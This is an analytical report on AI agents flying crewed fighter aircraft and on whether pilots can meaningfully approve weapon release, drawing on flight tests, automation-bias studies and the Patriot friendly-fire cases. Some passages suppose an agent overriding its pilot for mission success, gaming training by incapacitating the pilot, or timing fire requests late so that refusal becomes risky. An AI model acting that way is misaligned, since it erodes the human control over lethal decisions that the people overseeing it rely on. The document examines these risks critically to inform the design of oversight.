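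Engineers have also worked on software that keeps an aircraft within its limits, whether a human or an AI is flying it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of one such system, Guardrails, on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. In these tests a human pilot, rather than an AI, commanded how fast the aircraft should pitch and roll, and Guardrails smoothly blended those commands with a backup controller's to keep the aircraft safe. The pilots deliberately tried to force the aircraft past its limits, and Guardrails passed all 14 test points.

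In these flights, software supervised a pilot, reversing the usual roles. The Air Force tried a related idea with an agent in April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS that ran alongside the intercepts. Its engineers installed another developer's agent in the X-62A and evaluated rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its operators had set.

The same approach could restrict a weapon. For example, an operator could forbid launches outside a certain area, and the software could block any command that broke the rule. This works for limits that a computer can measure, such as position, height or time. It works much less well for a rule that only hostile tracks may be fired on, because the software would first have to determine whether a track was hostile.

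### Centaur in the Gripen E

The Swedish flights came closer to the decision to shoot, because they covered fights beyond visual range and the pilot received a cue to fire. They were part of Project Beyond, which Saab first presented in November 2024 and which Sweden's defence procurement agency funds. Jennings reports in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* that Saab wanted to use AI in existing fighters soon and to reduce the pilot's workload.

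Saab and Helsing flew a Gripen E with the AI agent Centaur three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The Gripen E has one seat, so one person did everything that the two people in the X-62A did. Once the pilot switched Centaur on, the agent had full control of the manoeuvring. Helsing (2025) announced that a safety pilot could take back control at any time. One of the pilots was Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer.

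In the engagements of 3 June against the Gripen D, Saab varied the starting distance, the speeds, and the angles at which the aircraft met. In some runs the testers also cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur would cope without outside help. The test was worthwhile because an enemy would try to jam those links, but Saab did not publish how losing the data affected Centaur's performance.

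*Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur* (Felstead, 2025) quotes Segertoft, Saab's Gripen chief, as saying that the Gripen E was "not a test aircraft" but a standard one with the latest software, and that it could fly with Centaur in civil airspace. AIN calls it a trials aircraft. Both descriptions could be true if Saab used one of its own trials aircraft with the same software that customers get. Whether the aircraft was standard matters because software that already runs on a standard Gripen could reach an air force much sooner than software that depends on the one-off X-62A.

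### Who was told to fire

Published accounts differ on whether Centaur gave its firing signal to the pilot or to the aircraft, but the companies' own announcements mostly settle this.

| Source | What Centaur did |
|---|---|
| Saab, in English | "cued the pilot to fire" |
| Saab, in Swedish | Gave the pilot instructions to fire |
| Helsing | "gave fire commands to the pilot" |
| Defence Industry Europe | "issued fire commands" |
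| Shephard Media | Gave autonomous commands that a pilot followed |

According to Helsing's announcement, the pilot received the fire commands. Defence Industry Europe left out the words "to the pilot" when it reported the same announcement, which makes it sound as if the agent had commanded the missile. In the Swedish version of its own announcement, Saab (2025) wrote that Centaur "gav piloten instruktioner att avfyra", or gave the pilot instructions to fire, which is stronger than a cue and close to Helsing's wording. In all three company statements, the signal goes to a human.

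Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) is the outlier. It reports that the first two flights took place in a simulator, and that on the third Centaur "executed autonomous commands that were followed by a pilot". Read literally, this means a human flew the aircraft on the agent's instructions, but both companies announced that the Gripen gave control to Centaur. They also contradict the claim about the simulator. Saab's Peter Nilsson told reporters that a Gripen E took off with the agent aboard on 28 May. Shephard may have garbled a true detail, since Saab mentions a real Gripen D only for the flight on 3 June, and the opponents on the earlier flights may have been simulated.

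Helsing and Saab are not independent sources. They ran the project together, and Saab owns 5% of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. Still, neither had an obvious reason to understate what its product could do. If Centaur had launched even a simulated missile by itself, at least one of them would probably have advertised it.

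The best reading of the evidence is that the pilot was in the loop for weapons, but the announcements describe nothing after the signal to the pilot. Neither company has disclosed whether the pilot ever ignored a cue, how long the pilot took to respond, or what the pilot looked at before agreeing.

The pilot's decision was also easy. The only possible target was a Gripen D from the same test, flown by a colleague, and no missile would leave the aircraft whatever the pilot did. The pilot therefore had no reason to refuse a cue except to practise refusing. The flights showed that Centaur can bring an aircraft to a firing position and alert a human, but they were a poor test of whether the human would catch a mistake.

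It also seems possible to change this arrangement without much new engineering. Nilsson's slides show a target engagement output, and Felstead also lists the delivery of "effects", which in these engagements meant missiles. Since Centaur also receives the rules of engagement, it might need only a connection to the weapon and permission to use it. It is not publicly known whether the Gripen E already has such a connection.

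### Saab's own agents

Saab was meanwhile developing agents without Helsing. *Saab*, an article by Johnsen (2026) for the Norwegian news site ABC Nyheter, reports that Nilsson revealed them at a briefing on 30 October 2026 and that the company issued a press release on 3 November. If Saab had been flying them for about two years by then, they first flew in late 2024, some months before Centaur.

The agents did a wider range of jobs than Centaur had in its first flights. According to AIN, these included assessing an area, denying it to an enemy, and judging the damage after an attack. Halldale Group reports that an agent also controlled the Gripen autonomously in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Saab intends the agents to support a pilot in the cockpit or to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside pilots.

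Saab has disclosed less about firing than it did in 2025. It has said who controlled the aircraft, but not who would have decided to shoot, whether the agent gave a cue, or whether there were even simulated weapons. The omission matters because an aircraft usually denies an area to an enemy by threatening to shoot. Saab says it built in safety and control from the start, but that is too general to answer these questions.

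Nothing in the new announcement withdraws Segertoft's assurance that the pilot remains in command, so the silence is not evidence that the agents fire by themselves. But Nilsson suggests that the Swedish air force could adopt the agents in "months, or single digits of years". A customer that close to using them needs to know what the pilot has to do before a missile leaves the aircraft, and outsiders know less about this for Saab's agents than for the experimental Centaur flights.

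### VENOM and the AIR programme

The US Air Force is also expanding from a single special aircraft to a small fleet by converting several ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model). Pilots first flew a converted F-16 in June 2026 to check the new equipment, and an agent took control in the air about a month later, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

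The pilot can switch control to the AI and back. DARPA calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", a phrase that *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes from DARPA's social media. The phrase refers to supervising the flying, and no one has reported any weapons in these tests.

The kit's design may allow it to control weapons later. According to DARPA, it connects to the aircraft's flight controls and "mission systems", which can include weapons as well as sensors. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general running the programme at DARPA, spoke more specifically of automating "flight controls and sensors" without changing the F-16's core software. On the public evidence, an agent in a VENOM aircraft can steer it and use its sensors, but there is no sign yet that it can release a weapon.

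VENOM matters mostly because DARPA will use its F-16s in Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the successor to ACE. AIR moves from dogfights to combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. DARPA expects this to prepare human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. The pilot would then direct several agents instead of supervising one agent as it flies one aircraft.

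Valpiani said AI could help people manage the complexity of long-range combat, but that "many hard questions remain" about how well it performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of war. Because he had overseen both the X-62A dogfights and VENOM, his caution is worth weighing against Kendall's confidence two years earlier.

### No live missile

None of these crewed tests is publicly known to have involved a live missile fired on the AI's own decision. In most of them, the opposing aircraft (the F-16s, the Gripen D and the T-38) had people aboard, so a real shot was out of the question whoever made the decision. A live test needs an expendable target, such as a drone, and a safety plan for a missile that goes astray.

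The Air Force might not announce a test in which an AI agent flying a crewed fighter fired at a drone, since it withheld even the scores of the 2023 dogfights. The lack of an announcement is therefore only modest evidence that no such test has happened. The evidence on the Centaur flights is better, because TWZ specifically reports that the weapons were simulated.

A live shot would not by itself show whether the pilot checked the target carefully or pressed the button out of habit. To find out, testers would have to give pilots some cues they should refuse, such as a cue to fire on a friendly aircraft, and count how many they refused in time. Neither Saab nor the US Air Force has published such a test.

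## Why is it hard to see a role for a human passenger?

In most of the flights so far, the person aboard was there to make the test safe. Once an air force trusts the agent, it no longer needs a safety pilot and must either give that person another job or leave the seat empty. Ichaso Franco, a Spanish lieutenant colonel and former fighter instructor, wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a multinational body that advises NATO. He finds it "difficult to imagine a human managing the air battle as a passenger" while the AI flies to a firing position and then either hands over the weapons or fires without authorisation. He finds it easier to picture a pilot who flies while the AI gives advice.

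The case against the passenger has four steps:

1. If the AI flies better than the person, the person should stop flying.
2. A person who isn't flying loses track of the situation.
3. A person who has lost track is badly placed to take over.
4. The aircraft still pays for carrying that person, in weight, life support, gentler turns and a life at risk.

If all of this is right, it is better to fly the aircraft with no one aboard, and anyone who still has to approve a shot can do so remotely.

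### Whether the AI flies better

The best-known evidence is the agent's 5–0 win over a weapons-school graduate in 2020, in a simulator that gave it perfect information. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), Javorsek, a US Air Force colonel who then directed the F-35's operational test team, credits that win to superior aiming and decision-making. Javorsek also describes Death Claw, a narrower success that automated the last part of aiming a gun. Test flights on the VISTA aircraft in November 2017 showed large improvements, and the pilots' comments were all positive. The pilot still did the rest of the flying, so a machine can be better at part of the job without making the pilot a passenger.

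After the Gripen flights, Marcus Wandt, the Saab executive and test pilot, told TWZ that it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support, and that the pilots who still had a chance would soon lose it. Wandt had flown with Centaur, but he also works for Saab, which wants to sell such agents.

It is easier to show that an AI pilot can win than that it is reliable. Javorsek compares air combat with self-driving cars, which he says must drive 275 million miles to prove they are at least as trustworthy as a human driver. In 2022 the Air Force had one aircraft for this kind of work and very few flight hours. Javorsek wanted the Air Force to convert whole squadrons of crewed aircraft, fly thousands of hours, and count the hours between the times a pilot had to switch the autonomy off. The VENOM F-16s are a small step in that direction.

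Somebody has to be aboard to switch the agent off, which gives the passenger a real job for a while, but that job shrinks as the agent improves. For manoeuvring alone, agents will probably outfly most pilots soon if they don't already, because engineers can keep improving the software but can't do much about human reflexes.

### What people miss when they stop flying

Automation can make its supervisors slow to notice a problem and work out what has gone wrong. A presentation published by NDIA, the US National Defense Industrial Association, calls these "out-of-the-loop" errors and attributes them to lapses in vigilance, changes in the feedback people receive, and the difference between doing a task and watching it. The term refers here to attention, so a pilot can be out of the loop and still be the only person who can fire the missile.

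Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, tested people who were close to pure passengers. Their 28 participants, with an average age of 23, played intelligence analysts in a simulated aircraft cabin. They looked for armed ships hiding among fishing boats and cargo ships while an automated pilot flew. A simple version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around the areas that enemy ships could hit. A more capable version avoided those areas by itself.

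After each run, the researchers asked people a question about what had happened. When there were few ships, people did about as well with either version. When there were many, 70.3% passed with the simple version and 44.4% with the more capable one, a difference of about seven people.

That result is weaker than it looks because the questions differed. After the busy run with the simple version, participants had to recall roughly how many red targets had appeared, but after the busy run with the more capable version, they had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area, which may just be a harder question. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at their display just as much when the more capable version was flying, so if their awareness did fall, it wasn't because they had stopped looking. A cockpit camera that tracks a pilot's gaze could miss this kind of lapse.

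The study is the best available match to the passenger's situation, but not a close one. The participants were not pilots, and they were searching for ships, which is slower work than air combat. Trained pilots would probably be better at keeping track, but they would also have more to follow in a fight.

### Taking over in time

In the same experiment, the software that kept the aircraft out of danger sometimes could not find a safe path when there were many ships. It carried on into the enemy's range without warning the participant, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant took over and rerouted it by hand. Some participants did not, which Agbeyibor and colleagues treat as over-reliance on the automation.

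When it worked, the more capable version still reduced damage in the busy runs. Its passengers were therefore usually safer but occasionally in trouble without noticing, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a person aboard as a backup. An alarm would presumably have helped, but it would have needed software that could detect its own failures.

There seems to be no public figure for how many seconds a fighter pilot needs to take over from an agent in combat, but the time available is easier to estimate. At the 1,200 miles per hour reported from the X-62A dogfights, two aircraft close a 2,000-foot gap in little more than a second, so a passenger who notices a mistake during a head-on pass can hardly do anything about it. There is more time at long range. Two fighters approaching each other at 300 metres per second each are 6 kilometres closer after 10 seconds, which is serious but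 may not be fatal.

Long-range combat also changes what a pilot needs in order to take over. A pilot who only has to judge a shot doesn't need to regain the feel of the aircraft, but does need to know which radar track is which. Participants in the simulator had similar trouble, and the questions they got wrong were about what was where. An agent that controls the aircraft perfectly doesn't solve this problem.

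### How researchers measured pilots' trust

A pilot who distrusts the agent has little attention to spare, but one who never watches it will miss its failures. Researchers on DARPA's ACE programme wanted to know how closely pilots watch the agent in practice. In one method Javorsek outlines, the pilot does a mission commander's work during a partly automated dogfight while a tracker on the helmet follows the pilot's eyes.

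In a similar study in real flight, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots fly nine live scenarios, managing a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how the pilots divided their gaze, how hard they worked mentally, how well they did the mission task and when they disengaged the agent. These measures were usable signs of trust, judged against conventional questionnaires. The researchers left for later work the question of whether the pilots had trusted the agent too much, too little or about right.

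That later work is difficult because the right amount of trust depends on how good the agent is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, sets out definitions that make this clear. Let A be the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, M the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and T the pilot's own estimate of A. Then

over-trust: T > M > A

under-trust: T < M < A

Suppose the agent would win a fight 60% of the time and the pilot 70%. A pilot who believes the agent would win 80% of the time will wrongly leave it in control. If the agent would actually win 80% of the time but the pilot believes 60%, the pilot will wrongly take over. By these definitions, being wrong about the agent does harm only if it leads to the wrong choice. A pilot who thinks the agent would win 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, is still right to let it fly.

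Taylor, of the company SoarTech, tried to help pilots get this right with a virtual-reality helmet display. It showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, warned of upcoming hard turns, and estimated the chance of winning, for example 75% within the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the offensive/defensive indicator useful, though some wanted it only when on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and the estimate was useless unless reliable. The agent also revised its assessments several times a second, too fast for a person to follow, so the display had to slow them down. Taylor adds that a good display must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the system less.

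*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a study partly funded through ACE, reports the most encouraging result for the passenger. Pilots performed combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without a system that helped them direct their attention. The experiment only simulated the agents' control of the aircraft. With the system on, the pilots did better at their tasks, reported a lower workload and trusted the agents more. Loss of awareness therefore depends partly on cockpit design, and the second step of the argument is less inevitable than it sounds. The extra trust is harder to interpret, since by Taylor's definitions more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it.

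How pilots feel about an agent may also be a poor guide to how they use it. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) found that Army aviators' stated trust was not enough to predict their use of automation. The situation mattered more, and aviators complied more readily when their workload was high. This is a problem for any plan to fill the passenger's time with other work, because a busier passenger may comply more readily too.

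### What it costs to carry a person

A crewed fighter needs an ejection seat, an oxygen supply and a cockpit, and it can't turn harder than its pilot can stand. In a TechCentral article, Arun Dawson mentions estimates that a pilot reduces an aircraft's kinematic performance by as much as 80%, though he acknowledges that the figure may be disputed. The figure is suspect because kinematic performance covers manoeuvring, accelerating and holding high speed, and one percentage for all of them means little without comparing two particular designs.

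CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare*, from an American defence think tank, has a good reply to the point about hard turns. A missile can already pull far more g than any fighter, so a human pilot can fire a missile to make the violent turns. Hard turns are also rare in long-range combat. Taking the pilot out of an existing fighter would not let it turn much harder, because engineers designed its structure around human limits.

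Cost is a better argument against carrying a human, though the figures are rough. Dawson cites a 2011 study that found a surveillance drone cost about half as much over its lifetime as a comparable piloted aircraft. Surveillance drones are a poor guide to the cost of fighters, but pilots are expensive to train, and NATO air forces are short of them.

The risk to the pilot's life is the hardest cost to argue away, since the enemy can kill or capture anyone aboard.

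The argument against carrying a passenger is much stronger for a new fighter than for an existing one. Sweden has already paid for the seats and oxygen systems in its Gripens, so leaving the pilot out would mainly reduce training and the risk to the pilot. Designing a new fighter without a cockpit would also save the cost of that equipment.

### Seizing control from the pilot

Ichaso Franco asks whether the AI should be able to take control without permission "to ensure mission success or aircraft survival". It makes sense to separate the two aims. Fighters already have systems that override the pilot to protect the aircraft. Ichaso Franco mentions fly-by-wire systems, which intervene when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. F-16s also have a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, which Javorsek dates to 2014. Both systems respond to dangers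 that instruments can measure and leave the pilot in charge afterwards. Letting an AI agent dodge a missile under the same conditions would be a fairly modest extension.

Letting the agent take control for the sake of the mission is much harder to defend. A pilot who breaks off an attack may have made a mistake, or may have realised that the target is an airliner. An agent that could take over to hold its firing position would overrule the pilot when the pilot's judgement is most useful.

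### If the pilot is unconscious

Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain but don't affect an AI agent. Ichaso Franco points out that the only way to gain an advantage over an opponent might be a manoeuvre that makes the pilot on board lose consciousness. He asks whether the AI should then use weapons autonomously, but doesn't answer.

An unconscious pilot can neither approve nor veto a launch. A blackout therefore prevents a launch if the pilot was in the loop, but leaves the weapon unsupervised if the pilot was on the loop. An air force that objects to unsupervised launches would have to make the aircraft detect the blackout and lock the weapons. That looks feasible, since Ichaso Franco expects the AI to have access to data about the pilot's health.

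With its weapons locked, the agent could still turn away, release decoys and fly home, but it would miss some good shots, and in some fights this would lead to the loss of the aircraft and the pilot. The opposite rule, letting the agent fire whenever the pilot passed out, has a worse problem. If the simulator modelled the pilot's condition, an agent rewarded for winning might score better after violent turns, and training would then push it towards knocking out its own pilot, even if nobody intended this.

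A pilot might also approve a shot at a particular aircraft and black out a second before the launch. A person has made the decision, much as with a missile already in the air, so it seems reasonable to let the launch go ahead if nothing about the target has changed. But the approval should lapse within seconds, because the pilot can no longer withdraw it.

Fighters usually fly in twos or fours, so if one pilot passes out, another may still be conscious. Ichaso Franco asks whether control of the formation should then pass to the AI or to a conscious pilot. The conscious pilot is the better choice for controlling weapons, because a person would still decide on each shot. But that pilot would need a working link to the other aircraft.

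### A person aboard can't be jammed

The main weakness of leaving everyone on the ground is the need for a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A pilot aboard the aircraft can fire without one. Dawson's article concludes that jamming may push designers either to keep a pilot aboard or to make the aircraft autonomous enough to fight when cut off. Jamming therefore helps the case for a passenger only if somebody insists on a human decision during the fight. Without that requirement, it is just as good an argument for letting the AI fire.

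In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, a companion paper to the ship-spotting experiment, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues apply similar reasoning to surveillance. Ground crews now operate drones such as the MQ-9 by satellite. If the satellites became unavailable, the US military might send operators up in aircraft that fly themselves. The idea is speculative, but it gives the passenger a good reason to be aboard, and the passenger's work of finding and classifying ships never involved flying.

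A pilot aboard can still lose information. Without the radar aircraft's data, the pilot in the Baltic flights would have had only the Gripen's own sensors to rely on when authorising a shot.

### Commanding other aircraft

Saab's answer to the passenger argument is that the pilot has more important work than flying. Segertoft told TWZ that an agent for long-range combat would give the commander "a lot of free brain power". This is convincing only if the commander's work justifies putting a person in the fighter. ACE's planners intended the commander to choose the strategy, rank the targets and pick the weapon, and the latest American tests have added directing uncrewed aircraft.

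*The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (Defense One, 2025) reports that a pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger combat drone over Nevada on 21 October 2025. According to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), crewed fighters flew alongside both types of CCA in the summer of 2026 but did not control them. Then, in early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level orders and the drone's software worked out how to carry them out, including in simulated combat tasks.

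The test shows that a fighter pilot can command an uncrewed aircraft from the air. It is weaker evidence that a passenger would have a role, because nothing in these accounts suggests that software was flying the F-22. The pilot apparently flew the F-22 while directing one other aircraft, which is manageable. But the US Air Force wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and eventually 1,000, so pilots may have to direct several at once, which would make it more attractive to let an agent fly their own aircraft.

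A second crew member could also share the work. Ichaso Franco notes that images of a two-seat version of China's J-20 have appeared and that Russia's Sukhoi was considering a two-seat Su-75. He suggests the next generation of fighters may benefit from a weapons officer. A second person would double the number of lives at risk, but the two could question each other's judgement.

A commander does not have to be in a fighter either. Someone in a radar aircraft farther back could direct the same drones more safely, but over longer links that are probably easier to jam. Someone outside the fighter can also authorise shots. When a YFQ-44A, which has no seat, fired a missile in July 2026, Air Force Materiel Command stressed that humans kept oversight of weapon release. The argument for putting either person in a fighter is that they would be close to the fight and could still make decisions when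 the links fail.

Commanding and authorising shots both require the pilot to keep following the battle, and the experiments suggest that this takes a well-designed cockpit and a moderate workload. A pilot who does this can justify being aboard in either role or both. Someone who only rides along, and might be blamed for a launch they had no chance to stop, would be better off on the ground.

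## Can the AI hand the firing decision to the pilot?

A pilot can take over the firing decision from an AI agent if there is time to check the target and the pilot uses it to do so. Long-range fights usually leave time for a short check, but dogfights leave hardly any. Even with enough time, pilots may not check well, because people under pressure often accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

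In this arrangement, the agent flies into the launch envelope and asks for a decision, and no missile leaves the aircraft unless the pilot consents. To decide properly, the pilot needs to know:

- what the target is
- how sure the identification is, and what it rests on
- whether the rules of engagement allow the shot
- who else is nearby, such as a friendly aircraft or an airliner that the missile might find instead
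- what will happen if the pilot holds fire.

The pilot can learn the rules of engagement before take-off, but cannot learn the identity of the target and anything near it until the radar finds them. The consequences of holding fire depend on where the agent has put the aircraft, so the pilot may have to rely on the agent's assessment of them.

### How much time the pilot has

The figures below are illustrative. They are again for two jets closing head-on at 600 metres per second, so the distance between them shrinks by 6 kilometres during ten seconds of thought.

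| Distance apart | Time until they meet | Share of that time used by 10 seconds of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 100 seconds | A tenth |
| 30 km | 50 seconds | A fifth |
| 12 km | 20 seconds | Half |
| 3 km | 5 seconds | More than all of it |

The pilot can't use the whole interval, because the missile has to be launched well before the aircraft meet. Suppose the missile can reach the target from 40 kilometres, and the agent is due to turn away at 25 kilometres to stay clear of enemy missiles. The jets close those 15 kilometres in 25 seconds. A pilot who spends three seconds on each of the five points above takes 15 seconds and fires at 31 kilometres instead of 40. That is feasible for one target, but judging two targets this way would take 30 seconds, longer than the 25 available.

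Ichaso Franco worries that the pilot could lose a good position or the chance to fire during these seconds of delay, though a missile fired from closer range has more speed left when it reaches its target.

In a dogfight, the aircraft may stay within a few kilometres of each other for minutes, but each chance to shoot is brief. A pilot asked to approve each shot would usually answer too late. The workable alternative is for the pilot to approve the target beforehand and let the agent choose when to fire, which is advance authorisation to attack one aircraft. This may be easier to justify than it sounds, because at this range the pilot can sometimes see what the target is.

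### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. It can lead a pilot to approve a shot at a friendly aircraft because the agent cued it (an error of commission) or to miss a threat because the agent gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

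Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how advice changes people's minds in a task similar to the pilot's. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

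Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with modest knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a switch could correct a mistake as well as cause one, so these figures measure how easily the AI persuaded people, not how often it misled them. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have got them 2.5, so they had little reason to stick to their first answers.

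Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age and skill.

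The future officers did much better than the civilians, but they still followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, which would be a lot if each one meant firing on a friendly aircraft. They were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so it also increased the future officers' trust without good reason.

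Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust the bigger problem, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues count anyone who didn't switch answers as having rejected the advice. They say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their 516 cadet trials nearly match the 524 expected if they included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four-ninths of them). If they did include all those rounds, they counted cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer as having rejected correct advice.

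Both surveys probably understate the bias to expect in a cockpit, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a pilot cued to fire sees the machine's answer first.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. Seventeen people watched a dim virtual landscape from a drone's viewpoint and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or not. A marker turned red or blue to show the AI's classification. One version of the AI answered instantly and was right 78% of the time, while the other took roughly a second or more and was right 90%.

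| | Instant AI | Delayed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the delay let people form their own view first. That is plausible, but they changed the AI's speed and accuracy together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also describe the blocks of trials inconsistently, as differing in the AI's speed in one place and in workload in another. The large drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong is better supported than the difference between the two versions.

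### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot's "Confirm" button belongs to its semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

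The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shootdown, on 22 March 2003, when a Patriot crew in Kuwait killed both people aboard a British Tornado. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as the Tornado descended towards its base. Their radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

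The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's inquiry concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

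This crew had more than twice the 25 seconds in the illustrative example but still made the wrong decision because it had little to check the symbol against. A fighter pilot would often have watched the radar track develop, which would help unless the pilot had stopped following the situation while the agent flew.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted to check each launch before it happened. According to Hawley, they left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher could fire by itself, and one did. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

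Accounts differ on what the operators believed. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew it had engaged an aircraft, since the track was false from the start. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In both accounts, people in three places accepted the same mistake, so their agreement was not an independent check.

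The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft on poor IFF (identification friend or foe), weak information sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating. That way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but the Patriots faced nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights. With so many friendly aircraft about, even a rare error is dangerous. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 friendly flights. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft.

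A pilot who receives a cue needs to know what share of cues point at real enemies. That share depends on how good the software is and how many friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby. An agent that performs well over an empty sea could therefore give far less reliable cues near a busy air route.

The Army later taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight of firing decisions. In 2017, Hawley still considered the training too short and argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. In a similar error in December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

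### How the AI shapes the choice before it asks

Neither the Patriot nor its crews chose where their targets flew. An AI agent in a fighter has more influence, because its flying determines how dangerous it will be for the pilot to refuse consent to fire. Suppose the enemy is almost certain to hit the aircraft once it comes within 24 kilometres. If the agent asks for consent at 48 kilometres, the pilot has 40 seconds to think and can still turn away. If it asks at 30 kilometres, the pilot has 10 seconds, and refusing may no longer be safe. The request on the display could look identical in both cases, but the pilot has much less choice in the second.

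The agent also picks which aircraft the pilot looks at. If there are four radar tracks ahead and the agent cues one, the pilot has less attention for the other three. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, cites the analyst Peter Layton's argument that AI favours easier targets. An agent rewarded for hits might well cue the aircraft it is most likely to hit, even when another is more dangerous.

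Training could also teach the agent to delay its requests to fire. If designers train it with a simulated pilot who refuses less often when time is short, late requests would produce more approved shots and a higher reward.

The pilot could avoid some of this by choosing the target first, much as ACE's planners intended, and leaving the agent to find a good shot at it. The pilot would judge the target's identity before the agent started manoeuvring, and would then mainly have to confirm that nothing had changed.

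### What could help the pilot decide

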